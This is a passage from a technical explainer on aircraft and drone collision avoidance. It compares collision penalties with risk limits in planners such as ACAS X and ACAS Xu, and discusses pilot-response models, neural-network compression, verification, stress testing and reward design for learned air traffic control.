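The factor δ can reduce the influence of later failures. The planner then chooses the most rewarding action among those below the limit.

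Sometimes every action's risk is above the limit, so the planner keeps an adjustable threshold for each belief. When the planner examines an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, it raises the threshold. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold by 1/99 as much. The threshold never falls below the risk of the safest action examined, so at least one action is always available. If every action has a risk of at least 5%, the threshold rises to 5% or more, and the planner exceeds the 1% limit.

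With a fixed limit, 3 of 100 aircraft runs ended in failure and the mean cost of alerts and reversals was 1.00. With the adjustable threshold, none failed and the mean cost was 0.74. In another test, where an agent has to work out its position on a line and stop at the right point, the adjustable threshold reduced the failure rate from 66% to 1%.

Moss and colleagues also compared the limit with penalties from 10 to 1,000 on that positioning task. At a failure rate of about 1%, the planner with the limit earned more reward than the results with those penalties would predict. For the aircraft problem, they compared the limit with only one penalty ratio, 100, and the planner with the limit reached the required safety level earlier in training. They acknowledge that adjusting the threshold may cause departures from the target.

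A risk limit is meaningful only for a stated set of encounters. In the US encounter model, about 3 encounters in 1,000 lead to an NMAC when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system, so an aircraft that ignored all traffic would meet a 1% limit on average. The encounters in the ConstrainedZero test were far more dangerous.

### The case for a price and the case for a limit

A collision penalty can still select an action when no action meets a risk limit. If the three available actions have collision risks of 5%, 8% and 20%, a strict 1% limit rules out all three, while a large enough penalty selects the first. A penalty also favors reducing risk below the limit. Suppose a short climb would reduce the risk from 0.9% to 0.1%. A 1% limit gives the ownship no reason to climb, but a penalty makes the climb worthwhile if a collision is penalized more than 125 times as heavily as the climb.

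A limit is easier to state and check than a penalty. Moss and colleagues point out that aviation requirements often take the form of a target failure probability, and Katz and colleagues note that the risk ratio is an internationally accepted measure of safety. Unlike a stated penalty ratio, a limit on the probability of an NMAC also keeps its meaning when an engineer changes the time step or the discount factor. However, it can be hard to know in advance which limits are achievable, which is why Lepird rejected limits on the individual measures.

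*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual formulation of a risk limit can also encourage a system to break the safety constraint whenever unsafe outcomes have a low cost. Suppose that avoiding an intruder always takes a 10-second detour and always works. Under a 1% limit on collisions, the policy with the shortest average detour avoids the intruder in 99% of encounters and flies into it in the other 1%, which saves an average of 0.1 seconds per encounter. The shadow price of a collision is then only 10 seconds of detour, which no designer would openly choose as the penalty. Schmid and colleagues propose minimising the cost of the safe outcomes only, arguing that the battery usage of a crashed quadcopter, for example, is irrelevant. Designers can also check whether a proposed limit is too loose by calculating its shadow price.

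Penalties and risk limits both depend on accurate risk estimates. If a planner underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, a 0.1% limit permits a true risk of 1%. With a penalty, the same error is equivalent to dividing the ratio by ten, and a designer who measures the policy's risk in separate simulations can correct it by raising the ratio. A designer could also tighten the limit, but it would then no longer match the regulator's figure. A very low limit is also hard to verify. Katz and colleagues note that estimating an NMAC probability of one in a billion by ordinary simulation takes billions of encounters, although oversampling dangerous ones reduces the number.

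The engineers who tuned ACAS X used both a collision penalty and a risk limit. They required the system to be at least as safe as TCAS on average over millions of simulated encounters, and adjusted the costs until it was. In flight, the system chooses by cost alone, so it can still issue the least dangerous advisory when no option is safe.

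## Why a larger penalty may not make flight safer

A collision penalty multiplies the collision probabilities in the model. If the model leaves out a danger, that danger has a probability of zero, and no penalty makes the system guard against it. A planner that draws too few samples to include a rare collision also treats its probability as zero. A larger penalty does not help once it is too late for any advisory to work. It also produces more alerts and manoeuvres, which carry risks that the model may leave out too.

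### Pilots who respond late

The early ACAS X tables assume that a pilot follows the first advisory after exactly 5 seconds. Suppose an escape works only if the pilot starts it at least 8 seconds before the aircraft meet. In the model, an advisory issued 15 seconds before they meet always works, because the pilot starts the escape with 10 seconds left. Alerting 10 seconds earlier would not lower the modelled risk, which is already zero, so no collision penalty, however large, would make the system alert earlier.

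Now suppose the pilot has a one-in-six chance of starting each second, beginning when the advisory appears. The average delay is still five seconds. With 15 seconds left, the pilot has eight chances to start in time, and the probability of missing them all is (5/6)⁸, or about 23%. With 25 seconds left, the pilot has 18 chances, and the probability falls to about 4%. The earlier advisory is now much safer, and the system will issue it if the penalty is large enough.

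Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, built pilots of this kind into the optimisation. In both of their models, the pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow a first advisory, and a one-in-four chance of following a new advisory when the system changes its advice. In the simpler model, a pilot who does not follow the new advisory stops following any advisory for the time being. In the fuller model, a pilot who is already descending may keep descending after the advice has changed to a climb. The fuller model must therefore record both the advisory on display and the manoeuvre the pilot is flying, which raises the number of states in the vertical table from about 472,000 to 1.75 million.

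The system cannot observe whether the pilot has decided to comply, so it keeps a belief about this too. It updates this belief every second by comparing the aircraft's vertical rate with the rate expected from each kind of response.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer computed one table for each random pilot and one for the pilot with a fixed delay. All three tables used the NMAC, alert, reversal and strengthening costs of the early ACAS X table. They then ran each table and TCAS through 500,000 encounters for each type of pilot. The intruder had no collision avoidance system.

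| System | NMACs per million, fixed delay | NMACs per million, simpler random pilot | NMACs per million, fuller random pilot | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for the fixed delay | 58 | 140 | 93 | 11.5% |
| Table for the simpler random pilot | 59 | 72 | 65 | 12.9% |
| Table for the fuller random pilot | 73 | 79 | 67 | 13.0% |
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 | 47.5% |

With the table for the fixed delay, NMACs rise by 142% when the simpler random pilot flies the aircraft and by 61% when the fuller one does. The table for the simpler random pilot roughly halves the NMAC rate with that pilot and performs almost as well with the fixed delay. It gives 14 more alerts per 1,000 encounters, or about 200 extra alerts for each NMAC it prevents with the simpler random pilot. The costs were the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from the pilot model.

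Even the simulated pilots with random response delays probably comply too reliably. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer chose the response probabilities to match standard average delays. If a first advisory stays in force, more than 99% of these pilots start to comply within half a minute. But in the Boston recordings, pilots often moved in the direction opposite to the advisory.

### When more alerts reduce compliance

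The pilots in these models respond the same way no matter how many false alarms they have had. Katz and colleagues cite fatigue and distrust as reasons to keep unnecessary alerts rare, but they don't quantify either effect. The Boston recordings show frequent RAs and poor compliance, which is consistent with alert fatigue but doesn't establish it, because some of the pilots could probably see the other aircraft.

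The parallel approaches that Smith studied provide more direct evidence, because pilots who switch off the frequent RAs there reduce their compliance to zero. It seems safe to conclude that frequent alerts can reduce compliance, but neither observation measures the size of the effect. Comparing similar encounters in regions with high and low alert rates would help to estimate it. The data may already exist, since TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every RA automatically and monitoring programmes collect the broadcasts.

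This example uses invented numbers to show how the effect could cancel the benefit of a larger penalty. Suppose that 1,000 encounters each have a 10% chance of an NMAC, another 1,000 each have a 1.5% chance, and an advisory always works if the pilot follows it. If the model assumes that the pilot always obeys, a penalty ratio of 50 gives an alert threshold of 2%, and doubling the ratio to 100 lowers the threshold to 1%.

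| Illustrative numbers | Threshold 2% | Threshold 1%, same compliance | Threshold 1%, lower compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Advisories that pilots follow | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| NMACs in the 10% group | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| NMACs in the 1.5% group | 15 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Total NMACs | 25 | 11.5 | 28.75 |

Halving the threshold reduces the NMACs from 15 to zero in the model but raises them from 25 to almost 29 in the example's real traffic, because pilots ignore more of the advisories that matter most. The lower threshold is safer only if compliance stays above about 78%.

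A Markov decision process for a single encounter cannot represent this effect, because a pilot's trust depends on alerts from earlier flights. The designer can, however, add it to the penalty for alerting. The 1,000 extra alerts cause 17.25 NMACs through lost compliance, or about 0.017 per alert, while each alert prevents only 0.0135 at the original compliance rate. A penalty that included this harm would therefore keep the system from issuing the extra alerts.

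### Manoeuvres that cause collisions

Induced NMACs, which occurred with both TCAS and the early drone policies, also limit what a larger penalty can achieve. Suppose every manoeuvre has a probability r of causing a collision in a way the model leaves out. The break-even rule calls for a manoeuvre when the modelled risk reduction exceeds 1 divided by the penalty ratio, but the true reduction is smaller by r. Once the ratio exceeds 1/r, raising it further adds only manoeuvres that increase the risk of collision on average.

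If r is 0.05%, this limit is 2,000. At a ratio of 10,000, the system also manoeuvres when the modelled reduction in risk is between 0.01 and 0.05 percentage points, and each of those manoeuvres adds more risk than it removes. In practice r varies between manoeuvres, so the turning point is less sharp.

Part of r comes from the other pilot. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* reports simulations from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) in which a slow response was worse than none. Two descending aircraft, both with ACAS Xa, turn towards a conflict. ACAS Xa advises the first to keep descending and the second to level off.

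- If both pilots respond in the standard way, the aircraft pass 659 ft apart vertically.
- If the second pilot never responds, the system tells the first pilot to climb instead, and they pass 450 ft apart.
- If the second pilot responds late, that aircraft has only just begun to level off when its advisory changes to a descent. The first aircraft has already started to climb, and an NMAC follows.

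A larger collision penalty does not correct this unless the model behind the table includes late responses by the other pilot.

### Planning for a range of models

A designer who is unsure of a probability can give the planner a range instead of a single value. A *robust POMDP* does this for the probabilities in an ordinary POMDP. It judges each policy by its highest expected cost over all the models in the range, and the best policy is the one for which this worst case is lowest:

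min over policies π of [ max over models T of E(total cost of π under T) ].

In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) solve such problems by repeating two steps. They compute a policy for one model in the range, then look for the model in that range that is worst for the policy. The next policy takes this worst model into account. Each policy is a controller with few memory states, so they can calculate a guaranteed limit on its worst-case cost instead of estimating it from simulations.

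One of their tests is an aircraft collision avoidance problem with 13,552 states. Every action carries a penalty of 1 and a crash adds 100, so a crash is as bad as 100 extra steps of flight. The probability describing how responsive the pilot is and the probability that the intruder changes direction can each lie anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

Over 20 runs, the median worst-case cost was 102.95, compared with 105.91 for the same kind of controller trained only on the middle of each range. The reduction of about 3 could come from a crash probability 3 percentage points lower, three fewer steps, or a mixture of the two. An earlier method for robust POMDPs reached 116.03, so planning for the worst case does not help much if the solver is poor.

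Planning for the worst case can lead to fewer alerts. Suppose an encounter has a 5% collision risk and an advisory always prevents the collision if the pilot follows it. The advisory cuts the risk by 4 percentage points for a pilot who follows 80% of advisories, and by 3 points for one who follows 60%. If each alert carries a one-time penalty, the collision penalty must be more than 25 times as large to justify alerting the first pilot, and more than about 33 times as large to justify alerting the second. Assuming lower compliance therefore makes this alert less worthwhile. Pessimism about the intruder usually has the opposite effect, because it raises the estimated risk of staying on the current path.

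The caution becomes excessive when the range is wider than the evidence justifies, or when the worst case combines values that rarely occur together. For example, suppose a collision happens only if the pilot follows a mistaken first advisory and then fails to follow its reversal. If the pilot follows each advisory with the same probability p, the collision probability is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.24 when p is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the probability can differ between advisories, the worst case is 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the reversal, and the collision probability is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

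With a crash cost of 100, the expected crash cost is then 32 instead of at most 24. The planner would accept a 28-step detour to avoid the encounter, although for any pilot with a constant p in the range, the detour adds more cost than it removes. Galesloot and colleagues use an evaluation that allows a similar mismatch, because the worst-case probabilities can change with the controller's memory state. They prove that this can only raise the calculated cost.

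Unlike a robust plan, which at least adds caution where the designer is uncertain, a larger collision penalty adds caution everywhere, including in encounters the model already represents well.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

Even well-chosen penalties can lose their effect when engineers compress the table to fit on an aircraft's computer. The full table for ACAS Xu's turn advisories takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had thinned it out to just over 2 GB, but that was still too large for older certified computers, for which less than 120 MB would be suitable. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced the table with a 2.4 MB neural network. The network takes the variables that describe an encounter and calculates a score for each of five options: no advisory, or a gentle or sharp turn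 to either side.

The scores of the best and second-best options are often close, so a small error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with heavier penalties for scoring the best option too low or any other option too high. It then reproduced 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74% after ordinary training.

A larger collision penalty can make the alert penalty harder to learn accurately. Julian and colleagues scale all the scores to a fixed range before training. If the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, the alert penalty is about 1% of the range. If the collision penalty rises to 10, the alert penalty is only about 0.1% of the range, and an error of 0.5% of the range would be large enough to hide it.

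The single network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, each for one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. They tested successive versions in 10 million simulated encounters.

| Version | NMACs per million | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
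| Table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First small networks | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After removing a sharp step in the scores | 156 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| After also training with online costs | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first small networks had 25% more NMACs than the table they were meant to reproduce. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert too early. This penalty starts abruptly at the edge of a region, and networks of this kind produce continuous functions, so they fit the step badly and the errors spread to other situations. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' output.

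The other cause was the training method, which widened the gap between the best option and the rest, so the online costs that ACAS X adds in flight were often too small to change the advice. Including those costs in the training largely solved this. The final networks matched the table on NMACs but still reversed their advice more often.

A network can be accurate on average and still make errors in the situations that matter. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 widely used prototype networks with the ACAS Xu tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the tables give no advisory, but in only 57 to 70% of states where the tables advise a turn. Compression may not explain the whole gap. The tables in this comparison have about 450 million states, while the table that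 Julian and colleagues compressed has 120 million, so the logic may have changed between versions.

### What a proof can establish

Simulation covers millions of situations, but a network accepts infinitely many inputs. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated range. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for networks whose units pass on positive values and otherwise output zero, and tested it on the prototype ACAS Xu networks. An engineer writes a property, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn", and the solver searches for an input that violates it. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds for the whole range.

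This proof concerns one piece of advice. Whether the aircraft avoids a collision also depends on how it moves and on the advice it receives in the following seconds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence of advice and movement. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

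Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid and works backwards from every possible NMAC. At each one-second step, it finds the situations from which the networks' advice would have led to the current one. If no chain of situations starts outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, they refine the grid and try again. They eventually found cases in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to an NMAC. With tighter limits on the ownship's speed, they proved the rounded system safe.

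These failures occurred under assumptions that favour the networks, and raising the penalty in the original table would not by itself have revealed them. However, they involve an early prototype, not the approved ACAS Xu tables.

Trying to prove a property can also reveal disagreement about what the system should do. Boniol and colleagues checked the five tables themselves against ten properties from the *Reluplex* work, and four of the properties failed in at least one table. Either those tables give poor advice in some situations or the properties do not describe good advice. Someone who understands the flight situation has to judge which is true, because a proof can only show whether a table satisfies a property.

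Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation by storing each table as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share one copy. Each diagram gives exactly the same advice as its table and takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB instead of 944 MB. But it stores only the best advisory, not the costs, so the system cannot combine costs for several intruders, average them over a belief or add online costs.

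### Searching for the likeliest failures

Random simulation finds few NMACs in a good system, and those it finds may not be the most likely ones. *Adaptive stress testing* searches directly for the most likely NMACs. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X. The method needed only a simulator that the researchers could restart and control, with no access to the prototype's internal logic.

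At each step, the search picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator, which determines random events such as an intruder's turn. It scores each step with the logarithm of its probability. Adding these scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest total is the most likely one. For example, a path whose steps have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 (0.025 overall) scores higher than a path with three steps of 0.2 (0.008 overall). A path that ends without an NMAC receives a large penalty that grows with the miss distance, which steers the search towards closer passes.

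The search found an NMAC in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters and 25% of the three-aircraft encounters. These are not failure rates, because the search chooses the random events and some of the resulting paths are extremely unlikely. In 1.5 million ordinary simulated encounters, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.28%, compared with 0.8% for TCAS.

The search is useful because it reveals what causes near mid-air collisions (NMACs). In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft. In others, a fast turn shortened the time available, or a pilot accelerated against the advisory before following it. Nearly every NMAC had more than one cause.

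In some three-aircraft cases, all three received instructions to fly at the same climb rate, so they gained no separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so when there are three, each can receive conflicting messages. The developers already knew of this fault. Raising the collision penalty would not remove it, because it arises from the coordination messages.

Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, so their search could not find failures that depend on sensor errors or pilots not complying, however likely those failures are.

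### Testing with the models used for tuning

If the final safety assessment of ACAS X uses the same models of pilots and sensors as the tuning did, it repeats their errors. Stroeve argues that certifying authorities should therefore use independent models and test the whole system of aircraft, sensors, pilots and procedures.

Altimeter errors test this argument. Safety studies usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then add a random error to the final vertical separation. This shortcut assumes that the error never changes the advice. In one of Stroeve's encounters, only one pilot responds to ACAS Xa, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart when there are no errors. When altimeter errors are included throughout the simulation, the system sometimes tells that pilot to descend faster instead of climbing, and an NMAC follows.

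Stroeve compared the two methods in four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have led to an NMAC without a collision avoidance system. The table gives the increase in the estimated NMAC probability when the simulation includes the errors from the start.

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
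| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the shortcut. In encounters with changes in vertical rate, sensor errors added more absolute risk to ACAS Xa than to TCAS, which supports this suggestion. The percentage increases alone are weak evidence, because ACAS Xa starts from a much lower risk in encounters with turns, so a small absolute increase is a large percentage.

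Variation in pilot response usually contributed more to the NMAC probability than sensor errors did, and it mattered far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Its contribution depended heavily on the pilot model, so a validation study that used only one model could be misleading.

Independent testers also cannot check the penalties behind the system, although they can measure how it behaves. The published standards for ACAS Xa and Xu describe the algorithms, and the standards body distributes the finished tables, but the standards leave out the decision model and the reward function.

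Trials with people have found problems that simulation missed. Katz and colleagues report that a nine-month evaluation of ACAS Xa in flights across the United States led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracking software. The benefit of an RA also depends partly on whether the pilot tells the controller about it. Pilots must follow an RA over a controller's instruction, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they know it is responding to one.

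For unmanned aircraft, Stroeve tested the part of ACAS Xu that guides a remote pilot away from traffic before an RA becomes necessary. Two drones flew at the same speed on paths that crossed at 45 degrees, and one pilot followed the guidance strictly, steering back towards the planned route whenever it allowed. That pilot's drone repeatedly turned away and back but never got past the other. When both pilots followed the guidance, the drones kept pushing each other further off course. In a run with random errors and delays, the first drone instead turned towards the other, briefly broke the required separation and passed 1.8 km behind it, which added only 3.3 km to its route.

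## Air traffic control and drone traffic management

Air traffic controllers keep many aircraft apart at once and act several minutes before a possible collision. A manoeuvre that separates two aircraft can bring one of them too close to a third. Researchers have applied Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning to this task, both for airliners and for dense drone traffic. The main penalty in these models is usually for a loss of separation rather than a collision.

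### Acting minutes ahead

Away from airports, two aircraft have typically lost separation when they are less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 ft apart vertically. A *conflict* is a predicted loss of separation.

Aircraft lose separation far more often than they collide. If every passing distance is equally likely, about 61 times as many aircraft pass within 5 nautical miles horizontally as within the 500 ft of an NMAC, and ten times as many pass within 1,000 ft vertically as within 100 ft. There would then be about 600 losses of separation for each NMAC and at least 6,000 for each collision. A designer who gives a loss of separation the same penalty as one manoeuvre therefore accepts 6,000 or more manoeuvres to prevent one collision.

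The available actions are changes of heading, speed and level, and acting early allows a smaller change. An airliner at 450 knots covers 37.5 nautical miles in five minutes, so a turn of 8 degrees takes it 5 nautical miles to the side. With one minute left, it would have to turn by 42 degrees to move the same distance sideways. But predictions five minutes ahead are less certain, so more of the early turns prove unnecessary.

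Speed changes work more slowly. An aircraft that slows by 20 knots needs nine minutes to open a gap of 3 nautical miles, but it stays on its route, which matters for air taxis in narrow corridors. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, tested whether speed changes could also work as collision avoidance advisories for such aircraft. Slowing down only postpones the collision when two aircraft meet head-on. In encounters based on US radar data, speed changes alone gave risk ratios 6 to 69 times as high as turns or climbs and descents. In another set of encounters, speed changes caused three to four times as many alerts.

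The discount factor also has to suit the longer timescale. At 0.95 per second, a penalty five minutes ahead keeps about one five-millionth of its value, so it would have almost no effect on the planner's choice of action.

### How one manoeuvre causes another

Suppose aircraft A, B and C will be side by side at the same altitude in a few minutes. The predicted gap is 7 nautical miles between A and B, and 8.5 between B and C. Each prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile. The chance of losing separation is then 2.3% for A and B, and 0.02% for B and C. The planner evaluates each pair separately and applies a one-off penalty to each manoeuvre.

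At a penalty ratio of 40, a manoeuvre has to reduce the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points, so all three aircraft keep their paths. At a ratio of 1,000, the planner acts on any pair with a risk above about 0.1%, which means any gap below 8.1 nautical miles:

1. B moves 1.1 nautical miles away from A to widen the gap to 8.1.
2. The gap between B and C shrinks to 7.4, and the risk for that pair rises from 0.02% to 0.8%.
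3. C moves 0.7 nautical miles away from B.

If more aircraft are spaced 8.5 nautical miles apart beyond C, the next one moves 0.3 nautical miles and the rest do not move, because each gap has 0.4 nautical miles to spare. Raising the penalty has the same effect here as making each aircraft larger. At a ratio of 100,000, the smallest acceptable gap is about 9.3 nautical miles, so every gap is too small and the chain of moves continues to the end of the row.

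A planner that considered all three aircraft together could move A away from B, into empty airspace, and leave C alone. The pairwise planner does not favour this option because its penalty for moving B does not include the penalty for then moving C. If each manoeuvre causes another with probability q, the average chain has 1/(1 − q) manoeuvres, or ten in traffic dense enough for q to reach 0.9. With a stated ratio of 1,000, the planner then accepts up to 10,000 manoeuvres for each loss of separation it prevents.

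### Avoidance systems in dense drone traffic

Planners often consider aircraft in pairs because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. Ong and Kochenderfer's method for resolving conflicts between drones works this way. *A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance* (Bertram, Wei and Zambreno, 2022) reports that computing the method's solution took seven hours and produced a 77 MB table, which each drone can consult quickly for every pair.

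In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) tested pairwise tables in a simulated 10 km by 10 km area. All the drones fly at the same altitude and avoid each other by turning at 5 or 10 degrees per second. The penalties apply to an NMAC (here, any pass within 150 m), to being close to an intruder, to issuing an alert and to turning sharply.

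One version of the system considers only the closest intruder. A more cautious version scores each action by its worst result against any intruder in range, as ACAS X does. A third version adds a correction from a neural network that Li and colleagues trained in simulation. The network receives data on several nearby intruders and on the drone's destination.

The table gives results for two take-off rates, in flights per square kilometre per hour. Route length is relative to a straight line.

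| System | NMAC rate at 40 | Route length at 40 | NMAC rate at 60 | Route length at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 1.00 | 85.5 | 1.00 |
| Closest intruder only | 16.3 | 1.25 | 29.0 | 1.30 |
| Worst case over all intruders | 8.2 | 3.09 | 92.3 | 7.69 |
| Worst case with correction (four closest intruders) | 5.1 | 1.44 | 17.4 | 1.62 |

The published rates are in NMACs per 1,000 flight hours, but they are probably too low by a factor of 1,000. A rough calculation for straight flights at the higher take-off rate gives 60 to 120 NMACs per single flight hour. The comparison between systems does not depend on the unit.

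At the higher take-off rate, the cautious system had more NMACs than no system. It made flights longer while new drones kept taking off at the same rate, so more drones were in the air at once. Once the traffic settled, routes 7.7 times as long would put about 7.7 times as many drones in the same area. Without avoidance, that crowding would raise the NMAC rate to about 660, so the cautious system was still preventing most of the NMACs expected at that density.

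Counting NMACs per flight hour also favours a system that lengthens flights. If speed stays constant, a trip at the higher take-off rate has about eight times as many NMACs with the cautious system as with no system. At the lower rate, the cautious system had half as many NMACs per hour as the closest-intruder system but about 25% more per trip.

Li and colleagues also simulated three drones that would have passed within 32 m of each other. The cautious system kept them at least 222 m apart but gave them the most winding paths. With the correction, the minimum separation was 184 m and the paths were more direct. Neither separation counts as an NMAC, so the extra 38 m made no difference by that measure.

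These tests compare ways of combining pairs of aircraft and do not vary the collision penalty. The correction accounts for several intruders together, and its reward also adds penalties for flying or pointing away from the destination. Training the same network without the destination penalties would show how much of the improvement came from each change.

### FastMDP and the price of a threat

Bertram and colleagues' planner, FastMDP, calculates values during the flight instead of storing a table. It relies on the fact that a goal's value falls exponentially with distance in a problem without randomness. A goal worth 200 is worth 200γᵈ from a distance d, where γ is the discount factor. The planner also predicts several possible positions for each intruder and places a circular threat zone around each one. The threat is strongest at the centre and fades with distance in the same way. The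 value of a position is the goal's value from that position minus the largest threat there.

The size of the threat matters most when traffic is so dense that every option lies inside some circle. Suppose γ is 0.9999 per metre, the goal is 5 km away and an intruder is 500 m away. Moving 100 m closer to the goal adds 1.2 to the value. Moving 100 m closer to the intruder subtracts 0.96 if the threat's size is 100, and 9.6 if it is 1,000. With the smaller threat, the aircraft gains value by flying close to the intruder on its way to the goal.

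Bertram and colleagues observed this in simulations of air taxis flying between landing sites, with 30 to 40 in the air at once. With a threat of 100, more aircraft arrived per hour than with larger threats, but there were more conflicts. They attributed the faster arrivals to aircraft cutting corners near busy landing sites, and rejected the setting as too risky. They found no clear difference between the larger threats. Each result comes from a single run with one random seed, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

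The same work compares three versions of a tree-search planner that make different assumptions about other aircraft. One version was given the other aircraft's planned actions, another assumed that they would fly straight, and the third assumed that they would turn at random. All three had the same rewards: 1 for arriving, −1 for an NMAC, −0.5 for passing within 926 m of another aircraft, and −0.001 per time step. The version that was given the planned actions had by far the fewest NMACs, while about the same number of aircraft arrived per hour with all three. FastMDP was almost as safe as that version without having the planned actions and ran about five times as fast, though somewhat fewer aircraft arrived.

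### Rewards for learned traffic control

Reinforcement learning systems for separation usually combine a reward for arriving with several penalties, and the combination can favour taking a large risk of a violation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) gives −100 for coming within 1,000 m of another aircraft, −10 for staying clear but missing the original path, and +100 for staying clear and returning to it. If the aircraft returns to its path with a violation probability of p, its expected reward is 100 − 200p, which is more than −10 whenever p is below 0.55. The best policy would therefore accept up to a 55% risk of a violation to get back on the path, even though the penalty for a violation is ten times the penalty for missing the path. In most encounters the aircraft can probably stay clear and return to its path, so this flaw may rarely affect its behaviour.

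The reward in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) has the same values as the tree-search planner's, but a loss of separation means coming within 10 km and an NMAC means coming within 200 m. Before discounting, the penalty for one loss of separation equals the penalty for 500 steps of delay. An NMAC ends the flight, so the aircraft also misses the reward of 1 for arriving, and the total reduction in reward is 2. If every passing distance is equally likely, one loss of separation in 50 is an NMAC. NMACs then reduce the reward by an average of 0.04 per loss of separation, compared with 0.5 for the loss of separation itself, so the system is mainly learning to keep aircraft 10 km apart.

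The reward also needs a penalty for manoeuvring. According to *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), an earlier reward kept aircraft safely apart but did not penalise speed changes. The revised reward adds a penalty for each change, much smaller than the one for approaching the 3-nautical-mile limit. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) has separate penalties for speed and altitude changes, plus a small penalty that accumulates over time. Without the time penalty, an aircraft could avoid conflicts by slowing down and waiting. In *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each drone is penalised for the number of conflicts it is in, for their severity and for turning off its original heading. Penalising the number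 of conflicts gives a drone some reason to avoid a turn that resolves one conflict and starts another.

For a human controller, the relevant measure of manoeuvring is often the number of instructions, because each one takes radio time. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) trains a system in BluebirdDT, a digital simulation of air traffic, to give small changes of heading or level. A penalty on these changes makes the system issue them in short bursts, and software then merges each burst into one realistic instruction. If the penalty applies to every small change, a 30-degree turn made of six 5-degree steps incurs six times the penalty of a single step during training, although the pilot hears one instruction in both cases. The designer would have to allow for this when choosing the ratio of the collision penalty to the manoeuvre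 penalty.

In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026), aircraft also earn rewards for following the stages of a shared corridor, so part of the separation comes from the route structure rather than individual manoeuvres.

### Learning to change altitude in layered traffic

Giving each altitude layer its own range of headings reduces conflicts between drones in level flight, but a drone that climbs or descends has to cross the other layers. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Improving Safety of Vertical Manoeuvres in a Layered Airspace*, Groot trained a neural network to control these crossings. The simulated traffic has 55 drones per square nautical mile, and two drones lose separation when they come within 50 m horizontally and 25 ft vertically of each other. The reward is 1 for reaching the right layer and −1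 for a loss of separation. There is no penalty for manoeuvring, and delay lowers the reward only through discounting, by about 18% for arriving 30 seconds later.

Groot trained four versions that controlled different combinations of climb rate, speed and heading. All four had fewer losses of separation but more conflicts than drones that ignored traffic. A conventional method that steers aircraft apart as if they were charged particles also had more conflicts. Groot attributes the extra conflicts to a "domino effect", in which avoidance manoeuvres take drones through more airspace and so towards more traffic. The other drones never reacted, so longer chains of conflicts could not develop. Because conflicts can rise while losses of separation fall, penalising every conflict would have been a poor substitute for penalising losses of separation.

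The version that controlled everything could have learned any of the simpler policies, yet it was not the safest. Groot concludes that training had reached a local optimum, a policy that small changes could not improve even though better ones existed. The penalties determine which policy is best, but reinforcement learning may not find it.

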